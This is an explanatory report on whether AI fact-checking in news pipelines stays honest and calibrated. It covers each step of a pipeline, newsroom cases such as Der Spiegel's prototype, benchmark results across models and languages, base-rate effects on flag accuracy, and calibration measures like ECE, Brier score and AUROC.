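# Can AI fact-checking in news pipelines be trusted to stay honest and calibrated?

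## What AI does in a news pipeline, and what honest and calibrated mean

Fact-checking means deciding whether the evidence supports a factual statement. Some journalists check their own outlet's articles before publication. Others, at organisations such as Full Fact in Britain and PolitiFact in the United States, check what politicians and social media users have said in public. Software has helped with parts of this work for about a decade. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now attempt all of it, from picking out claims and searching for evidence to giving a verdict (a label such as "true" or "mostly false") and summarising or translating the result. A news pipeline is the whole chain from source material to what the reader sees. A news intermediary is a company or system that restates or judges original reporting before it reaches the reader.

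The first tools looked for claims but did not judge whether they were true. ClaimBuster, described in a 2017 paper, used cues such as sentiment, names and sentence length to sort sentences into non-factual statements, unimportant factual claims and claims worth checking. FEVER (Fact Extraction and Verification), a dataset and research competition from 2018, required systems to find a sentence in Wikipedia that bore on a claim and decide whether that sentence supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) cited Full Fact's interviews with professional fact-checkers from 24 organisations, most of whom did not expect anyone to use automated verdicts in the foreseeable future. Researchers have since built systems that do every step. In November 2026, Arya, Yenne and Kumar presented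 RealTiCheck, which uses language models and web search to take a claim through to a verdict, in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. They compared it with seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than a day old.

### One claim through seven steps

Suppose a minister says in a radio interview that unemployment "may have fallen by 3%" over the past year. In this fictional example, the number has no clear unit and the claim is hedged, both of which are common difficulties.

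The first step is to select a claim to check. A human checker would listen to the interview or read a transcript, and weigh the harm a false claim might do against the effort of checking it. A model can transcribe the interview, score each sentence by how much it deserves checking, and rank the results. During one general election, Full Fact used an early language model to sort the parties' claims into types such as numerical claims, predictions and personal beliefs. The minister's sentence is hard to classify this way because it contains a number, but "may have" makes it look like a guess. If the model classifies it as an opinion, it is left off the list, and probably nobody notices because nothing records the omission.

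The next job is to find out whether anyone has checked the claim before. Politicians repeat themselves (Donald Trump made one false claim more than 80 times), and checkers can answer many repeats with one good article. They used to depend on memory and keyword searches to find earlier checks. A model can compare meanings, so it can also catch paraphrases and versions in other languages. The risk is that an old check can look like a closer match than it is. A two-year-old check of "unemployment fell by 3%" has nearly the same wording as the minister's claim but concerns different figures. Nakov and colleagues similarly note that a claim about infection rates can be wrong today and correct next week.

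A professional fact-checker gathers evidence from primary sources, such as official statistics, and from interviews with experts, which is much of why a single verdict can take hours or days. A model instead writes search queries, fetches documents from the open web or a curated collection, and extracts the passages that seem to bear on the claim. When Arya and colleagues restricted RealTiCheck's evidence to mainstream news, its macro F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that weighs every verdict class equally) improved by 5.9%. Restricting the evidence to relevant documents improved the score by 14.7%, and using both filters improved it by 19.1%. Filtering can't help when the evidence doesn't exist, and many governments choose not to publish reliable statistics.

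The next step, claim verification, produces the verdict. Suppose the statistical office reports that the number of unemployed people fell from 2.00 million to 1.94 million, a fall of 3%. In a labour force of 40 million, that takes the unemployment rate from 5.00% to 4.85%, a fall of 0.15 percentage points. The minister's 3% is therefore right for the headcount, but twenty times too large if listeners took it as percentage points off the rate. Explicit numerical claims are among the easier ones to check automatically. Nakov and colleagues give the example of a claim that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, which software can test against official statistics. The arithmetic in the minister's case is just as easy, but it is harder to decide which reading to check. A human checker can ask the ministry which one was meant, whereas a model may pick one and give a verdict that doesn't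 mention the other.

Summarising used to be a sub-editor's job. A model asked for one line might produce "Unemployment fell 3%, minister says", which is short and fluent but sounds more certain than the minister did. Such a change in how sure a statement sounds is a certainty shift. Summarising can also introduce worse errors, such as false quotations. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running record of mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a *New York Times* article that quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre attacking "turncoats", a word he had not used. An AI tool had presented its summary of Poilievre's views as a quotation, and the reporter used it. The correction came more than two weeks after publication.

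Translation adds more choices. In German, "könnte gesunken sein" keeps the minister's "may have fallen", while "dürfte gesunken sein" reads just as well but means that unemployment probably has fallen. The translation also has to say either "Prozent" or "Prozentpunkte", and a model that picks "Prozentpunkte" turns a vague claim into a false one. A human translator faces the same choices but can ask the desk what the minister meant.

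At the publication step, an editor traditionally chose the headline, label and placement, and was responsible for any correction. A model can now fill a fact box or answer a reader without anyone reviewing the output first. Published fact-checks can also become evidence in later ones. Many fact-checkers tag their articles in a machine-readable format called ClaimReview, which lets search tools such as Google's Fact Check Explorer find them. A wrong verdict on this minister's claim may therefore turn up later as an "earlier fact-check" when another minister makes a similar claim.

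### A newsroom example: Der Spiegel

The German news magazine Der Spiegel has tried to add an AI model to its strong human checking process. Its research and checking department, the Dokumentation, is among the largest in the world. The department's head told Digiday, a trade publication, that a 2008 University of Hamburg paper had counted 1,153 corrections by the Dokumentation in a single issue. The department still cannot check everything Der Spiegel now publishes in a day, so it built a prototype to take over the first pass.

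The Online News Association (ONA), a journalists' organisation, describes the design in its *Case Study*. A checker pastes in an article, and a model such as GPT extracts the factual statements: names, dates, places and specific claims. AI agents then test each statement against the model's stored knowledge and web searches. The tool gives every statement a confidence score and flags those with low scores for human checkers to investigate.

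In this design, people use the confidence score to decide which statements to investigate properly. A false statement with a high score may get no investigation, so the design's safety depends on the accuracy of its scores. The first source of evidence, the model's stored knowledge, is also weak because it comes with no document that a checker can open. Der Spiegel planned to add searches of its own press database, which would help. The database holds millions of articles, and Der Spiegel's AI director told Nicoud (2024), in *Meet the AI leaders*, that 90% of them are not on the open web. By then the department had built a separate feature for questioning that archive in ordinary language. In a debate about conscription, it found about 250 articles and produced summaries, timelines and a list of contradictions between them.

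It is unclear how far the checking tool has developed since the case study, which described it as in beta, with a broader rollout under consideration. ONA (2024) invited journalists to a session about it that November. Der Spiegel's *Fact-Checker (m/w/d) Nahost* (2026), a July job advertisement for a Middle East specialist, shows that human fact-checkers still examine finished articles, including pictures and graphics, before publication.

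### Three settings, three kinds of risk

An editor reviews the output of Der Spiegel's prototype before any reader sees it. News organisations mostly say they accept AI only in this setting. The rules of the German news agency dpa, which include a directive dated June 2026, give AI "only a supporting role" and leave the final decision to a person. They also list checking and verifying among the skills that AI does not replace (dpa, 2026). The interview study summarised in the European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* found the same attitude among fact-checkers, and no fundamental gap between their practice and the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations. Some newcomers give AI a larger role. Kessler (2026), in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line*, announced Sourcebase News, where some articles will begin as AI-generated text that experienced journalists then edit and verify.

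All of this depends on the review taking place. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken printed an AI-generated fact box with errors about an author's prizes and books. Politiken had a purpose-built tool that drew on its archive, and its procedures required human approval. Tobitt recounts that someone used an open AI tool instead, and nobody checked the result.

When a chatbot or search summary answers the public directly, no one reviews the answer first. The reader gets a verdict written on the spot, often in private, and a later correction has no obvious way to reach them. The operator can still control which sources the system uses. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, runs a chatbot that draws only on about 12,000 sources its journalists have vetted and cites the publishers behind each answer. *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel,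 2026) reported its launch in France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom. Vetting should keep most forgeries out of the evidence, but it cannot ensure that the answer matches the sources it cites.

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, works in a much more exposed setting. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Fake-Schlagzeilen auf X machen Grok zum Teil der Täuschung*, described forged headlines on X that their makers had tied to real historical cases. When Grok replies to such a post, it does damage because it appears to be an independent party confirming the false connection.

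The third setting is the labelled note, a short text that a platform attaches to a post to correct it or add context. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which shows a note only after contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. A model can draft such notes. Everyone who sees the post sees the same note, so a mistake reaches the whole audience at once, but critics can also see and contest it, which they cannot do with a private chatbot answer. Timing is also difficult because, for some viral claims, over half of the spread happens within ten minutes of posting. If the platform waits for raters to agree, the note may appear after most readers have moved on, but publishing it sooner means less checking.

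### What honest and calibrated mean

A system's honesty is a property of its output and implies nothing about intentions. An honest system makes only claims that its evidence supports, attributes that evidence correctly, and discloses its uncertainty and limits. It can still be wrong, for example if it reports a figure that the statistical office misprinted and cites the table as its source.

Honest rewriting requires faithfulness. A summary or translation is faithful if it adds nothing to its source and states each claim as strongly as the source does. The invented Poilievre quotation breaks the first condition, and "Unemployment fell 3%" breaks the second. A faithful summary can still be false if the article it summarizes is false.

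Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it judges with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. It takes many verdicts to tell whether a system is well calibrated.

A fact-checker can be accurate but poorly calibrated. If it judges 1,000 claims, gets 900 right, and assigns 99% confidence to every verdict, its accuracy may be respectable. But an editor who trusts the 99% figure will expect ten errors and publish a hundred, without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

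A well-calibrated checker can also be of little use. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 claims are false, and a second checker labels every claim "70% likely to be false". Its calibration is perfect, but it only repeats the base rate, the share of false claims in the material, so it doesn't help an editor decide which articles to hold back.

Suppose the number of unemployed in the minister's example had jumped from 1.8 million to 2.0 million the year before it fell to 1.94 million. A chatbot answers, "Unemployment fell last year. The minister's figure of 3% matches the official count." Both sentences are correct, but a reader who knows nothing else will think unemployment has been steadily improving, although the fall reversed less than a third of the earlier rise. Nakov and colleagues list "correct but misleading" among the outcomes that a simple true-or-false label cannot express. Teresa Dapp, who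 heads dpa's fact-checking team, told Leuschner (2026), in *What is true, what is false?*, that her team asks what has been taken out of context as well as what is true and what is false. A tool that extracts statements and scores them one at a time, as Der Spiegel's prototype does, is poorly suited to catching this kind of error, because the missing fact is not among the statements.

Sometimes the honest output is to abstain, which means declining to judge a claim because the evidence or the confidence is too weak. Abstaining would be the right response to the minister on the day of the interview if the statistical office had not yet published. But a system that abstains on everything makes no errors and helps nobody. Abstention also needs its own label. RealTiCheck decides whether the available evidence supports a claim, and its "not supported" label covers both claims that the evidence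 contradicts and claims for which there is no evidence yet. A professional fact-checker will probably keep the two apart, but a reader who sees "not supported" next to the minister's name may well take it to mean "false".

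## Testing the verdicts: how often AI judges a claim correctly

Researchers usually test an automated checker by giving it claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged and counting how often its verdicts match theirs. Professionals make mistakes, so a match does not prove that a verdict is true, but a better measure is hard to find for thousands of claims at once. Scores range from no better than guessing to above 0.9 out of 1. Much of that variation comes from differences in the evidence available to the model.

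### The PolitiFact test

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on the same 6,137 American political claims, drawn from PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever had made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer "Not enough information". The researchers sent the claims directly to the models, not through public chatbot products.

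Working from memory alone, the standard models had macro F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.32. Choosing among the six labels at random would score about 0.16. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average than their standard counterparts, and one of Google's scored slightly lower. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.38.

Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.26 to 0.76 and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash probably made little use of search, since it gave a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, while both GPT models cited at least one in more than 60% of theirs.

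The researchers then supplied evidence themselves. GPT-3.5 wrote summaries of 24,451 PolitiFact articles, and a search tool picked the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning to each claim. Two people compared a sample of 100 summaries with the original articles; one found no errors, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average with these curated summaries.

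| Model | Macro F1 without summaries | Macro F1 with six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |

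The percentage gains were largest for the models with the lowest starting scores. A mid-sized Llama model had the largest gain, 351%, rising from 0.15 to 0.66, but still scored below GPT-4o with web search and no summaries. GPT-4o with search had the smallest gain, 21%, which brought it to 0.92, the best score in the study. More sources did not always help, since GPT-4o mini scored higher with the summaries alone than its search version did with both search and summaries.

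Using six labels also makes the test harsh. "False" and "Pants on Fire" differ only in whether the claim is ridiculous as well as inaccurate, and an editor deciding whether to print a claim would hardly care which of the two applied. The best setup recognised just 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, but at least 93% of the claims under every other label.

### How much of the gain is lookup

A serious objection to the curated result is that models could have scored well by copying. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the right summary was among the first six for 98% of the claims, so a model could find the summary that dealt with the same claim and repeat its label. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can get from good evidence to the correct label, but their experiment does not separate that ability from copying.

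Amatya and Setty (2026), who work on the system of the fact-checking company Factiverse, tested large models on pairs of claims and evidence passages in *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*. When they deleted phrases such as "we rate this false" from the passages, the models' accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points. The models therefore relied somewhat on the stated verdict, but they kept most of their accuracy without it. Even with those phrases removed, the professional fact-checker who wrote each article had already done the hard part by finding the relevant statistics and comparing them with the claim, and the article usually makes the conclusion obvious.

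The web search result has the same weakness. GPT-4o's search version linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim being tested in 46% of its answers. Finding an existing fact-check is useful when a politician repeats an old claim, but the result is much weaker evidence of how well the model would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

When the lookup finds no relevant summary, the honest response is to abstain. The models were told to answer "Not enough information" in that case, but they often gave a verdict anyway, and many of their abstentions came when they had been given the right summary. Retrieval failed for only about 3% of claims, so failing to abstain had little effect on the scores. It would matter far more in a newsroom that mostly handles new claims.

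DeVerna and colleagues also examined which sources the GPT search models cited. The models cited PolitiFact most, and other fact-checkers, the Associated Press, CNN and government sites were also prominent. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible. The sources leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact from the count. The researchers measured lean by who shares a site's links on Twitter. A site scores −1 if only Democrats share them and +1 if only Republicans do, and PolitiFact scores about −0.3. Because this measures a site's audience, it does not show that the cited articles were slanted or that the verdicts favoured one party. The lean could come from the model or its search engine, or highly rated outlets may tend to have left-leaning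 audiences. Still, conservative readers may have less reason to trust a checker whose sources they don't use.

### Newer models

All 15 of those models date from 2024 or early 2025. Tests of 2026 models mostly use a simpler true-or-false verdict, so comparing their scores with the 0.1 to 0.3 above wouldn't measure progress. Even GPT-3 agreed with PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time in an earlier study that reduced the six labels to two.

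*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested seven commercial models on 800 claims. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims and the share of false claims that a model judges correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. When details of who had posted the claim were removed, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 0.79, while Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.63) and GPT-5.4 mini (0.62) scored lowest. Those two called 68% to 70% of the true claims false. Their scores imply that they caught more than 90% of the false claims, but reporting only that figure would hide how often they rejected true ones. Both are small, cheap models, the natural choice for a pipeline that has to check thousands of sentences a day.

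The full-sized GPT-5.4 has a milder form of the same bias. As a side check, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) had it score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, then used a cutoff score to separate true from false. The model correctly labeled 90.8% of the false and mostly false claims but only 65.7% of the true and mostly true ones, for a macro F1 of 0.725. Because 1,958 of the claims were false or mostly false, about 96% of its "false" verdicts were right, compared with only about 42% of its "true" verdicts. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same claims.

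Part of this suspicion may come from the test material. A true claim usually reaches a fact-checker because somebody doubted it, so it tends to sound less plausible than an ordinary true sentence in a news report. A model could do better on ordinary news sentences, but an editor would have to test that before relying on it.

### Languages and topics

English political claims are easier for models in one respect, because models have seen so much English text. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, assembled 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked five models to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" without supplying any evidence. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73% of the claims it judged, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims.

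Over all the claims, then, GPT-4o was right on about 42%, wrong on 15% and gave no verdict on the rest. The older GPT-3.5 was less accurate on the claims it judged, at 69%, but it abstained on only 17%, so it was right on about 58% of all claims and wrong on 25%. Choosing between them requires the abstention rate as well as the accuracy figure. A newsroom where a wrong verdict would do serious harm should prefer GPT-4o's pattern, while one that uses verdicts only to sort a queue might prefer GPT-3.5's.

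GPT-3.5's error rate varied greatly by language. It was 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German, but 41.9% in Polish, 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian, which is about what random guessing would produce. The rate also differed by topic, at 21.9% for health and pandemics and 37.1% for the economy and the environment. These effects compounded, and the model was wrong 67.6% of the time on older Serbian claims about the economy or environment that were stated as facts.

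All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions, an odd result that the study's title refers to. GPT-4o judged 65% of the first kind correctly and 79% of the second. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models respond to tone and plausibility, which help more in judging a heated opinion than a flat statement with a wrong number in it. If so, that is a problem for checking news copy, which consists largely of flat statements.

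Some of these gaps may reflect the archives rather than the models. Fact-checkers in different countries choose different claims, and a model that tends to answer "false" will look better where most of the claims they check are false. But the odds of error were still higher in Arabic, Italian and Polish than in English after the researchers controlled for several other features of the claims. The gap between facts and opinions also depends on how GPT-3.5 sorted the claims into those two types, although a manual check found that it sorted 48 of 50 correctly.

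The 2026 comparison by Amatya and Setty suggests that larger, newer models have not removed the language problem. Each model had to decide whether a passage supported a claim, refuted it or was mixed. The test had 300 examples in each of 28 languages. The average macro F1 scores were close enough for the differences to be chance: 0.65 for GPT-5.2, 0.62 for Factiverse's own model, which is small enough for a newsroom to run on its own hardware, and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6.

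In English, the small model scored 0.80, against 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. The test favored the small model, because the company trained it partly on feedback from experts using its own product and drew the test examples from the same product. The large models were far better in Amharic, Akan and Hindi. The models differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The paper's estimates per thousand decisions are $0.008 for the small model, $0.70 for GPT-5.2 and $5.40 for Claude Opus 4.6. A publisher working in several languages can't predict how well a model will do in the others from its size or its English score.

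### From one subject to another

A checker can also fail when the subject changes but the language doesn't. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested complete systems, from finding evidence to giving a verdict, on four collections of claims. SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition, had the best macro F1 of any system on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims written by experts. Its score fell from 0.70 there to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, a set of claims from social media posts about the climate.

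A very simple program did much better on ClimateCheck, scoring 0.59. It ignored the evidence and learned which words tended to appear in true and false claims. Its score partly reflects a flaw in the collection, since wording alone should not predict so many verdicts. It also shows how badly the search for evidence went. A post such as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares almost no vocabulary with the scientific abstract that would support it, and a system had to find that abstract among 394,269 others. In one such case, the search returned a study of sea-surface temperature instead.

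The competition limited entrants to openly available models and modest hardware, so a stronger model might be expected to cope. Usmanova and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection drawn from fact-checking websites. They kept the model and the instructions the same and changed only the evidence:

| Evidence supplied | Accuracy on AVeriTeC | Accuracy on ClimateCheck |
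|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 81% | 69% |
| Passages found by matching words | 38% | 60% |
| Passages chosen by human annotators | 87% | 71% |

On AVeriTeC, the model was much less accurate with bad evidence than with none. Letting it ask for a second search raised its accuracy there from 38% to 48%, but did not help on ClimateCheck. The samples are small and the search method was crude, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Some of the drop with bad evidence may also come from honest answers that the benchmark marks wrong, since a model that has to judge a claim by irrelevant passages should answer "not enough information". Still, the finding fits with RealTiCheck, where filtering out irrelevant and unreliable documents clearly improved results. For a newsroom choosing a system, the quality of its search may matter more than the choice of model.

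In the same study, Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models, one of them Opus 4.8 itself, review 40 verdicts that the benchmarks had marked wrong. Both models thought 38% were either mistakes in the benchmark or open to argument, so the researchers treat any gap between systems of less than about five points as noise. They also found that every system was very poor at recognising "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking", with F1 scores of roughly 0.2 or lower. That label comes closest to the case of the minister whose figure is correct but misleading.

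### Memory, leaked answers and breaking news

Claude Opus 4.8 judged 81% of the AVeriTeC claims correctly without seeing any evidence. General knowledge and the wording of the claims probably account for some of this. Another likely source is leakage, meaning that the test answers were in the model's training data. Fact-checks are public web pages, and AVeriTeC itself has been available since 2023. A company that collects web text to train a model can easily pick up both the claim and the verdict, and the model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out.

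Leakage is hard to prove from scores alone, and some evidence points against it. Saju and colleagues compared claims from before and after GPT-4o's training cutoff, the date at which its training data officially ends. The model scored 73% on the earlier claims and 80% on the later ones. If memory explained most of its success, it should have scored lower on the later claims. They suggest that OpenAI may have continued to adjust the model with newer data, that a later claim may concern an earlier event, or that the model may have been reacting to style. False claims may also have made up a larger share of the later material. Memory also gave little help to the models in the PolitiFact test, which scored poorly without search even though many of the articles had been online for years.

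A more direct test of whether a checker uses its evidence is to take the evidence away. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and numbered sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. A checker that relies on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the justification is gone.

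They measured the first step with a score called immediate sensitivity:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion ÷ accuracy before it)

Scores range from 0% for a checker that never switches to 100% for one that always does. On the Wikipedia claims of FEVER, GPT-4o mini was initially 87% accurate but had a sensitivity of only 55%, meaning it kept 45% of its original accuracy after losing the sentences it had cited. Some of that is legitimate, because another sentence in the document may also support the claim. But it still kept 22% after four rounds of deletions. On scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, it kept no more than about 3% by then, which suggests that memory interferes most with familiar encyclopedia facts.

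Deng and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model. They trained the first in the standard way, on claims with their evidence and correct verdicts. It reached 96% accuracy on FEVER, but its sensitivity was only 11%, meaning it nearly always kept its verdict. They trained the second on the same examples plus copies with the evidence removed, and taught it to abstain on those copies. It was also 96% accurate, but its sensitivity was 99%. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two models, although only the second model's citations deserve to be taken seriously. The better grounding came with lower accuracy on climate claims, at 75% against 84% for the standard version. The models in this study are small or no longer new, so larger ones may behave differently.

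Breaking news lacks most of what helps a model judge archived claims. There is no fact-check to look up, and the event happened after the training data was collected. The evidence is also limited, since early reports may contradict each other and official figures may not be out. A model that relies on its training data will describe the world as it was before the event. DeVerna and colleagues did not test models on breaking news, and they warn that performance may be worse on new claims.

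In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play the part of various American adults and rate the believability of 280 claims about events after its training cutoff, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, it rated true claims only 0.77 points higher than false ones. The gap was 1.27 points when the model had some general knowledge of the topic, and 0.28 when it reported no factual basis for judging. The false claims came from another AI model and the evaluator had no search tool, so the results show how the model judges claims without memory of the events or outside evidence, not how a full news pipeline would perform.

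Fresh test claims help with both leakage and realism. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark that accounts for time, has a model write new claims from several outlets' reports of an event, so the exact claim and its verdict are not already on the web. RealTiCheck goes further by testing on claims less than a day old. Newsrooms should give results like these more weight than a higher score on an archive of old claims.

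### The same checker in an archive and in a newsroom

Even a test free of leaked answers can mislead if its mix of true and false claims differs from the mix in news articles. Most sentences in a professional news article are true, but most claims in fact-checkers' archives are false because fact-checkers choose suspicious statements to check. Guo and colleagues analysed 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had checked in 51 languages between 2019 and 2024, and found that 76.3% were false, 19.4% were unclear and only 4.3% were true.

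For example, suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and clears 90% of true ones, and a newsroom runs it on 1,000 claims from its own copy, of which 20 are false. The 90% and the 20 are assumptions, not measurements. The archive column leaves out the unclear claims.

| | 1,000 claims of news copy | 1,000 claims from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 20 | 763 |
| True claims | 980 | 43 |
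| False claims flagged, correctly | 18 | 687 |
| True claims flagged, wrongly | 98 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | over 99% |

In both columns, the checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Most claims in the newsroom are true, so the true claims it wrongly flags far outnumber the false ones it catches, and only 18 of its 116 flags are right. On the archive, almost every flag is right, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that result.

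Verdicts of "true", by contrast, are more reliable in the newsroom than on the archive. In the newsroom, the checker rates 884 claims true, and only two of them are false. That result is less impressive given that 98% of the copy was true before anyone checked it. On the archive, the checker rates about 115 claims true, and roughly two-thirds of those are false.

The assumption of 90% is also generous for true claims. GPT-5.4 caught 90.8% of false claims in the PolitiFact data but cleared only 65.7% of true ones. At those rates, the same 1,000 claims of news copy would produce about 354 flags, and 5% of them would be right. Ordinary sentences are probably easier to clear than the disputed ones PolitiFact selects, so the share of correct flags may be higher in practice. A checker that catches 18 of the 20 errors could wrongly flag no more than 18 of the 980 true claims, under 2%, if half its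 flags are to be right.

A tool can still be useful when only 16% of its flags are right. An editor who investigates its 116 flagged claims finds 18 of the 20 errors. Without the tool, the editor would have to check all 1,000 claims to be sure of finding more. But the tool would do real damage if it issued verdicts without an editor's review, because it would label 98 correct statements as false along with the 18 errors.

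## Testing the confidence: when a stated probability can be believed

An editor who receives 116 flags from a checker and has time to review only 30 will want to start with the most likely errors. The editor could rank the flags by the confidence score on each verdict, and might be able to skip some claims if their scores are high enough. Both uses fail if the scores are wrong, so researchers compare a system's stated confidence with how often its verdicts are right.

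### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose a checker states 95% confidence in 150 verdicts, of which 120 (80%) are right, and 70% confidence in another 50, of which 30 (60%) are right. The checker is overconfident because it is right less often than its stated confidence implies. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting stated confidence along the bottom and the share of right verdicts up the side. A well-calibrated checker's points lie on the diagonal, and both of this checker's points lie below it.

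Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into a single number. It sorts the verdicts into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, this is 0.75 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.25 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.1375, so the stated confidence is off by nearly 14 percentage points on average. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in the larger group. The gap in the smaller group is less conclusive, because a checker whose true accuracy was 70% would get 30 or fewer out of 50 right about 8% of the time.

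Opposite errors within a group can cancel out. If a checker states 80% confidence for every claim and is right 95% of the time in English and 65% of the time in Serbian, its ECE over an equal number of claims in each language is 0. In tests by Saju and colleagues, accuracy varied so much between languages that a multilingual publisher should calculate ECE for each one.

The Brier score works on single verdicts and needs no groups:

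Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one

A lower Brier score is better. A right verdict stated at 95% confidence gets a penalty of 0.0025, while a wrong one gets 0.9025. The penalties for the 200 verdicts add up to 39.875, so the Brier score, which is their average, is about 0.199. If a verdict's real chance of being right is q and the checker states p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so the checker can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

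AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. Pick one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random:

AUROC = chance that the right one has higher confidence + ½ × chance of a tie

An AUROC of 1 means that every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than random ranking. The example has 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has higher confidence in 2,400 pairs and ties in 4,200. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (2,400 + 2,100) / 7,500 = 0.60.

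The table compares this checker with two others that give the same 200 verdicts and differ only in the confidence they state. One replaces 95% with 80% and 70% with 60%. The other always states 75%, which is the overall accuracy.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 70% | 0.1375 | 0.199 | 0.60 |
| 80% or 60% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.60 |
| Always 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |

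The checker that always states 75% has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original, but an editor can't use it to decide which verdicts to doubt. Changing the stated probabilities to 80% and 60% removes the overconfidence without improving how well they rank the verdicts. A vendor could truthfully advertise an ECE of 0 for either version, so a buyer should also ask for the AUROC.

Judging a method by ECE alone can lead people to trust it most where it is worst at separating true statements from false ones. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that derives confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to text, using matching true and false statements in eight languages. The method had its lowest ECE in Hindi (0.060) and Thai (0.064), the two languages where it was worst at telling true from false, with AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.60. In English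 its ECE was much worse, at 0.158, but its AUROC was 0.78.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words of output, but the scores tend to be too high. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 23.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence on scientific claims, and 39.4 points for GPT-4o mini's on HoVER, a set of claims that require combining several facts.

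Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. If it labels the claim false in eight of ten samples, the confidence is 80%. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, which adds up when a newsroom checks thousands of sentences a day. Sampling also doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split each answer into single claims and scored each claim by repeated sampling, the model's own check, or a mixture of the two. On ordinary trivia, sampling gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.006. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, GPT-4o's own check gave an ECE of 0.412. The difference is worrying because many of the claims fact-checkers handle are popular misconceptions.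 Abbasli and colleagues conclude that confidence signals are not enough for such questions, and that the system needs outside evidence or some other active check.

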